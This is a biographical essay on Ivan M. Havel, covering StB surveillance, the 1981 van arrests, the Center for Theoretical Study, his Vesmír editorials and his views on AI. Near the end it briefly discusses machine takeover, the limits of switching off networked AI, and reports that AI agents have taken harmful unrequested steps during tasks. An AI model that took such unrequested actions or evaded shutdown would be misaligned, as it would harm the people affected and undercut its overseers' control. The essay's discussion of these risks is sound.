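Havel most likely did not sign Charter 77, at least not in its first years. If he had signed in January 1977, the Academy would hardly have kept him for almost three more years, or let him chair the programme committee of an international symposium that same year. He lost his post at ÚTIA at the end of 1979 because he repeatedly refused to sign a condemnation of the Charter. This doesn't show that he had signed the Charter itself, since other people who had not signed it lost their jobs in the same way.

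The StB kept a file on Havel, now archived under the number 844731, with the code name "Sáva". The StB gave code names to the people it watched as well as to its informers, so the name does not show that he collaborated. According to Wohlmuth Markupová, his first experience with the secret police came before the Charter, in what she calls the "Mathematician" case. The pressure continued through the 1980s.

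Her biography was the first work to treat the StB's actions against Havel as a whole. She drew on StB documents, literary texts and interviews with Havel, who was her main witness, and with Horáková, Neubauer and both Paloušes. Neubauer pointed out that the people involved may never have noticed the connections she was drawing between events. She agreed, and wrote that a historian partly creates such connections. The file is firm evidence that the StB was watching Havel, but the account of what his activities meant to him rests largely on what he and his friends remembered decades later.

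In his Memory of Nations interviews, Havel said that dissidents generally believed they were under constant surveillance, and that they were wrong. They most feared a microphone in the ceiling, so they would point upwards and write down anything sensitive. Havel thought an informer in the room was a better source for the police, because he would pass on only what mattered, while a recording of a heated debate is almost impossible to make out.

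He had some reason to think so. In the 1950s he had joined a group of his brother's young friends who met at the Slavia café, and he stayed with it into the 1970s. He told *Babylon* (2013) that some of the group's members were revealed after 1989 to have been informers.

### The French van

In 1981 the Czechoslovak authorities stopped a French van that was bringing literature from the West. The couriers were two French lawyers, named as Thonon and Anis in a Masaryk University teaching project on the smuggling of exile literature. *Czechs on trial* (1981), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, states that the authorities held them for three weeks and then released them.

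Jan Kavan, the Czech émigré who had organised the trip, told the paper that the van's load included Czech émigré publications from France and Italy, fiction and poetry by banned authors, recordings of forbidden rock bands and folk singers, and specialist foreign-language books unavailable in Czechoslovakia. He maintained that nothing in the van linked it to the people the police had accused. But the case was still open, and he would have had good reason to deny a link even if there was one.

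The police raided the homes of many dissidents on the same morning. They detained Havel and Olga Havlová, searched the flat and took everything, including his complete set of Expedice. Havel recalled in 2018 that the interrogator was annoyed at having to read all the books to find out what was wrong with them, and said he had found objectionable things in Bondy.

Havel spent four days in custody. He explained that the police normally had to release a detainee after two days but could hold him for two more if they charged him. They charged Havel with subversion of the republic in collaboration with a foreign country, which carried a sentence of three to ten years. For the first two days he thought about what might happen to him. After his release, he concluded that the police had nothing more to get out of the case and stopped worrying about it.

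Havel was never tried, but the charge stayed open, which he took as a deliberate attempt to keep him afraid. He was unsure how long this had lasted, and said "nearly ten years, or eight". Eight is the better figure if the case ended with the regime, since the revolution of November 1989 came about eight years after the arrest. The evidence for the length of his custody and the exact charge is also mainly his own account, given 37 years after the arrest. The brief biography accompanying the interviews confirms that the state charged him with subversion and never brought him to court.

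Others fared much worse. In April 1982 the committee VONS (1982), which defended people it considered unjustly prosecuted, announced in a Charter movement bulletin that the sociologist Jiřina Šiklová, the writer Eva Kantůrková and the journalists Karel Kyncl and Jan Ruml had been released from custody. They had apparently been detained over the same van.

The Monday seminars continued until the end of the regime despite the open charge. Their one long interruption came in 1986 and 1987, when builders were renovating the flat and the police began to detain speakers.

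The authorities were more successful in keeping Havel out of print. He told *Babylon* that he had published mathematical papers without difficulty in the 1970s but could not do so later. *Robotika* appeared in 1980 only because it had lain unnoticed at the printer's for five years. In 1987 the magazine *Vesmír* printed his article on artificial intelligence under the name Lantayová, which his wife was using at the time, because the management was nervous about his own name.

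## The Center for Theoretical Study, Vesmír and public views on AI after 1989

On 17 November 1989 Havel joined the student march that set off the revolution in Prague. He told Babylon that he first believed the regime would end during that march, and felt surer the following week, on a balcony above a packed Wenceslas Square. In between, foreign radio reported that the police had killed a student. The report was false, but Havel thought it led parents to join the protests after years of keeping quiet so that their children could study.

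He had never signed Charter 77, because Václav had advised the rest of the family to leave signing it to him, but now he took a formal part in politics. According to the Center for Theoretical Study, he sat on the council of the coordination centre of Civic Forum, the leading movement of the revolution, until June 1990. In a 2011 Radio Prague interview, *Ivan Havel and 140 years of Vesmír magazine*, he explained that he did not want to become a politician and had always been more drawn to science. He spent three months of 1990 at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and lectured at nine American universities and colleges.

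### An institute in two parts

The CTS began in 1990 as a unit of Charles University. In 1993 the university and the Academy of Sciences agreed to share it. The head of the Academy signed the agreement in person, which Havel remembered as a great event. He described the arrangement in a 2009 iForum interview, *Neviditelné úspěchy* ("Invisible Successes").

The CTS as a whole has no legal personality. One part belongs to the university and the other to the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, and Havel admitted that the whole was a little symbolic. It also cannot hold accreditation to teach, so its academic board gives expert advice and does not vote on academic titles. Ivan Chvatík, who ran an archive at the Institute of Philosophy, became co-director in 1993, probably to represent the Academy's side.

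By 2009 much had changed since the original agreement on the CTS, including the Academy's statute, so the partners needed a new agreement. Václav Hampl, the university's rector, and Pavel Baran, the director of the Institute of Philosophy, signed it in early January. It sets out how the CTS may use its name, how it chooses its director, deputy and academic board, and how long they serve. Havel compared it to instructions for use. He thought no formal rules could help with the research itself, or with getting people from different fields to understand one another.

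Havel represented the CTS at the signing, but he was no longer its director. His directorship ended in March 2008, according to the Center's page *Doc. Ing. Ivan M. Havel, Ph.D*, and he stayed on as a researcher. His entry at Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, gives 1998 as the end date. That cannot be right, because his CV of February 2002 still lists him as director, and it is probably a slip for 2008.

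### Looking for a common language

Members of the CTS came from the natural sciences, the humanities and the social sciences. They had their own projects and publications, and Havel also wanted the institute to let them influence one another. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Ing. Ivan Chvatík, Dr.h.c* calls it an institute for advanced study, where scholars can work for a time away from the routine of a faculty. Members meet at regular working seminars on particular topics. The center also holds seminars for outside specialists and hosts visiting scholars from around the world and two-year postdoctoral stays, according to its *About CTS*.

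When an iForum interviewer asked whether a word or a number could sum up what united so many fields, Havel chose a word. He said that even if mathematics is the basis of all science, as many people believe, understanding a colleague from another field depends more on grasping what they mean by their concepts and what they want to find out. Technical fields usually have a clear goal, while the goal at the CTS was understanding.

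His example of such a word was "complexity", the subject of a seven-year research programme that the members shared. The programme was past its midpoint in January 2009, so it must have begun by mid-2005. Havel conceded that the term was hazy, but he thought this was a reason for philosophers to take an interest. The term came mostly from mathematical physics and the theory of nonlinear systems, though biologists and cognitive scientists used it too. He also applied it to society. The world was then in an economic crisis, and nobody really knew how it had arisen or what to do about it.

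In *Cybernetics Still Alive* (2008), an essay funded by the programme, Havel showed what he hoped to gain from such words. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded sixty years earlier, studied processes such as feedback and control in animals, machines and societies alike. Havel called a concept transdisciplinary if it is meaningful in many disciplines in this way. One of his examples is the phase transition, an abrupt change in the overall order of a large system. Freezing water is the familiar case, but he also mentioned burning trees, rabid foxes and indecisive voters. A fire in a sparse forest soon dies out, but past a certain density of trees it can spread from one end to the other.

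He took a more abstract example from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. In a random Boolean network, every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and a randomly chosen rule determines its next state from the states of a few other units. A network of n units has only 2ⁿ possible overall states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same cycle. If two units copy each other, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again, while (1, 1) never changes.

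Large networks behave in two main ways, depending on factors such as the average number of inputs per unit. In ordered networks, most units freeze and only small isolated groups keep changing. In chaotic networks, cycle length grows exponentially with the number of units. Near the border between the two, a change in a single unit can start an avalanche that reaches distant parts of the network. Havel compared this to the way a mutation, a slogan or a joke can suddenly spread everywhere.

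He was also interested in systems with two levels, such as a language and the individual utterances of its speakers. The language provides the rules for each utterance, and the utterances together slowly change the language, although no speaker controls the process or need be aware of it. Scientists often speak of higher and lower levels of reality in this sense, but Havel preferred "domains of discourse" because "level" suggests a fixed hierarchy. Each domain, such as molecular biology or quantum physics, has its own objects and laws, and researchers understand the relations inside a domain much better than those between domains. He thought this was partly because human minds can grasp only a few domains at once, and partly because specialisation has created barriers of language and method.

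The weakness of these comparisons is that two fields can share a word without sharing an explanation. We may learn little about voters from a model of burning trees. Havel knew that many of the borrowings were metaphors, and valued them for suggesting hypotheses nobody would otherwise have thought of. But he also believed that science was about to find universal principles for all such collective systems, and that everyone would be astonished by how simple these principles were. He did not name any, though he thought statistical physics had made relatively good progress towards them.

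In 2009 Havel said that the institute's joint efforts were not very visible because understanding between disciplines usually affects people's work only indirectly. As evidence, he said that former members still praised the institute for the inspiration they had found there in distant fields. This evidence is second-hand, and a lack of results could never count against his claim.

The CTS did produce some visible results. It hosted a workshop called "Brain, Mind, and Physics" in 1993, and a 1998 workshop gave its title to *Is There a Purpose in Nature?* (2002), which Havel edited with the biologist Anton Markoš. The most substantial output came from the Jan Patočka Archive, which is part of the CTS. Chvatík has edited 28 books by Patočka since 1990, including 18 volumes of the collected works. But this work began in samizdat, where the collection had reached 27 volumes by 1989, so it probably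 owes little to conversations between disciplines. The book with Markoš is better evidence that Havel's idea worked, though one volume and his own essays are a small output for 18 years.

The main theme of the CTS in 2026 is the Anthropocene, the period in which people have become a major force shaping the planet. According to the CTS's *Natural and artificial intelligence*, Jan Kulveit coordinates its research on the risks of AI and on how to keep AI systems safe and in line with human values.

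### *Vesmír* and its editorials

Havel's other post of 1990, at the magazine *Vesmír*, was an unpaid sideline. People from the magazine asked him to help give it a new character, and he accepted, although he knew he was not suited to daily editorial work. Ivan Boháček, the managing editor and Havel's main friend at the magazine from before the revolution, handled that work.

In the summer of 1990, Vesmír replaced most of its editorial board. Havel and his colleagues looked for younger members, among them the geologist Václav Cílek, the environmentalist Josef Vavroušek, Markoš, and two friends from the home seminars, Zdeněk Neubauer and Jiří Fiala. Censorship had ended, and they wanted a livelier style and less scientism, by which Havel meant the ideology that science has the only right answer to everything. They also opened the magazine to philosophy, sociology and other humanities.

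As a young subscriber, Havel had found the old *Vesmír* an escape from what schools had to teach, and he did not think it had been simply a mouthpiece of the regime. In the early 1950s it published Patočka's writing on the educator Comenius, and it carried debates about whether quantum mechanics left room for chance, a sensitive matter because official doctrine favoured determinism. Havel wanted the new *Vesmír* to publish articles on genetics that a mathematician or physicist could follow, since secondary-school students could then follow them too. He told Radio Prague that it was difficult to get hard-working scientists to write them.

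His main contribution was the editorial. He wrote the first one because the new magazine needed an introduction, then another, and continued monthly until 2011. He thought of the editorials as essays. They fill three books: *Open Eyes and Raised Eyebrows* (1998), *Raised Eyebrows and a Stirred Mind* (2005) and *A Stirred Mind and a Magic World* (2013). Each title after the first begins with the second half of the previous one. Havel compiled the index to the third book by hand because he could not stand books without one.

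One of its entries is the vicious circle, which Havel believed philosophers feared for no good reason. In a vicious circle, solving B requires a solution to A, and solving A requires a solution to B. In pure logic, neither can be solved. In the real world, he argued, every trip round the circle takes time, so no contradiction arises, and anyone who solves a little on each trip gradually approaches a solution. He compared this to standing between two mirrors, where the reflections seem endless but each arrives a little later than the last and is less interesting.

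A pair of equations shows how this can work. Suppose x = 1 + y/2 and y = x/2, so each number depends on the other. If we guess that y is 0, then x is 1, which makes y equal to 0.5. That makes x equal to 1.25 and y equal to 0.625, and the next round gives about 1.31 and 0.66. The values are approaching the solution, x = 4/3 and y = 2/3.

The method works only if, as Havel required, every round solves something. With x = 1 + 2y and y = x, the same procedure gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from the solution, which is −1 for both. Havel mentioned that a circle can also start to oscillate. He was right that circles are often harmless in practice, but someone in one still has to find out whether it is harmless.

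Another entry is Baron Munchausen, who pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own pigtail. Havel said this was why he wore a small pigtail himself. English speakers talk of bootstraps instead, and he pointed out that computer scientists had adopted the word as a technical term for how a computer loads its own system.

In May 2008 Havel published a piece in *Vesmír* called "Things That Care of Themselves", one of several works he later reused in *Cybernetics Still Alive*. Judging by its title, it is probably the source of that essay's passage on autopoiesis, a theory of what makes something alive. An autopoietic system has a boundary that lets some things through, and processes inside the system produce that boundary and keep renewing the system's components. The standard example is a living cell, with its membrane as the boundary. An insect colony does not qualify, even though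 it may govern itself, because its boundary is only social or territorial. Havel added that self-production differs from reproduction, which some biologists also require of living things.

### Teaching and the 1992 summer school

Because the CTS could not teach, Havel taught elsewhere in the university. He held a position in the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Mathematics from 1990 and became a docent (associate professor) in 1992. He also taught at the Faculty of Mathematics and Physics.

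In the same year the Czech Technical University held a large international summer school on AI. In their tribute for the university, Štěpánková and Mařík credited Havel with a significant part in organising it. He also lectured there. His paper in the volume *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* dealt with the philosophical implications of connectionism, the approach to AI that uses artificial neural networks. This was very different from *Robotika*, in which robots acted on explicit models of their surroundings.

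He also drew on this paper in 2008. A connectionist network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the signal from every unit connected to it by the weight of that connection, and the sum determines how active it becomes. In the more interesting networks, the weight of a connection increases when the units at both ends tend to be active together. Activity changes quickly, while the weights change slowly as the network learns. In a network that is too rigid, new patterns hardly ever form, and in one that is too chaotic they disperse at once. Havel suspected that the best state was between these extremes, as in Kauffman's networks.

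He wrote in 2008 that such systems were better than ordinary step-by-step algorithms at tasks like recognising patterns and learning. That claim has held up very well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, though they mostly learn by methods other than the one he described.

### Machines that can and machines that want

Havel discussed machines taking power, a subject *Cybernetics Still Alive* does not deal with, in an interview with the daily Lidové noviny on 19 July 2014, headlined "Až se počítače utrhnou ze řetězu" ("When computers break their chain"). He distinguished a vague fear that machines would acquire human intelligence and a human lust for power from a worry about what computers would do to human culture.

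The English cyberneticist Kevin Warwick had warned of robots more intelligent than people. Others predicted that such machines would design still better ones, faster and faster, until computers surpassed people as far as people surpass apes. Some expected this "singularity" as early as 2045. Havel did not, and added that luckily he would not live to see it.

He called these forecasts speculation because they rested on unclear and unspoken assumptions. He said intelligence has many dimensions, whereas "more intelligent" has a definite meaning only on a single scale, such as a universal IQ test. Computers had long been better than anyone at remembering facts, searching texts and calculating with large numbers, but this did not make them better at creativity, inventiveness, intuition or wit. In 2026, AI is still much better at some things than at others, but inventiveness is no longer a safe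 example of a weakness, because AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Havel also objected that being able to do something is different from doing it. A computer might one day be able to build an improved copy of itself without help, but he questioned whether it would want to or would even think of it. He was right that ability does not guarantee action, but a machine does not need desires of its own if people give it the goal. In 2026 AI does a growing share of the research that leads to better AI, because companies have assigned it that work. AI agents have also taken harmful steps that nobody asked for while pursuing a task, so the distinction is less reassuring than it seemed in 2014.

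This objection rested on Havel's view of freedom. A computer can act at random, but he did not count chance as freedom. He thought that to decide freely, one must first be aware that one exists, and he did not believe that anyone could reduce such awareness to a physical or biological process, or write a program for it. He did not rule out that a machine might become aware by itself. It might then tell us, he said, but we would not have to believe it. He also wondered whether something unforeseeable might emerge in a huge neural network without human intervention. No result since then has settled whether a machine can be conscious. But developers train today's systems rather than programming each ability, so our inability to program something is now weaker evidence that a machine will never do it.

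Havel wasn't reassured by the thought that people can always switch a computer off, either. In his view, computers now formed a worldwide network, so if one was switched off, others would take over at once, or someone else would switch it back on. This is still a serious problem in 2026, when AI agents can work in large groups across many computers.

Havel's guess about how machines would surpass people was partly right. He thought they might do it by "brute force" alone, using enormous speed and memory in place of human insight, as a chess program does when it runs through vast numbers of possible games. Modern AI does need immense computing power, but much of its ability comes from learning, which makes it closer to the networks in his 1992 lecture than to a chess program of that kind.

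The cultural changes seemed more pressing to him because they had already begun. He argued that people who let machines do their thinking gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, and he already relied on his laptop's memory more than on his own. Calculators had weakened people's arithmetic, keyboards were replacing handwriting, and people were getting worse at expressing themselves clearly in speech and writing. In 1990 he had been amazed to get a reply to an email from across the ocean within moments, but by 2014 he sometimes spent a whole morning sorting his messages. He conceded that online friendships might prove enriching in twenty or thirty years, and he liked *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with a computer program. His remarks about lost skills are the most relevant part of the interview in 2026, now that AI can write a letter or an essay for anyone who asks.

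His last major statement appeared in December 2019 in *70 let podivné vědy* (70 Years of a Strange Science), which he edited with Mařík and Štěpánková and illustrated with his own line drawings of old men. In *About Cybernetics after 70 Years of Its Existence*, Lacko (2020) counted 23 contributions to the book, written with the help of nine set questions. Warwick also contributed.

In the motto of his own chapter, Havel wrote that even in the coming millennia, people far apart will find it slower and harder to meet in person than to exchange information. He expected "cyberculture" to change how people behave, form communities and conduct politics, and saw this already happening on social networks. He wanted sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers, as well as computer scientists, to think about it. Štěpánková and Mařík found the passage oddly apt when the pandemic came a few months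 later. It fits the AI of 2026 less closely, because Havel was writing about people communicating through computers, and many people now talk to the computer itself.
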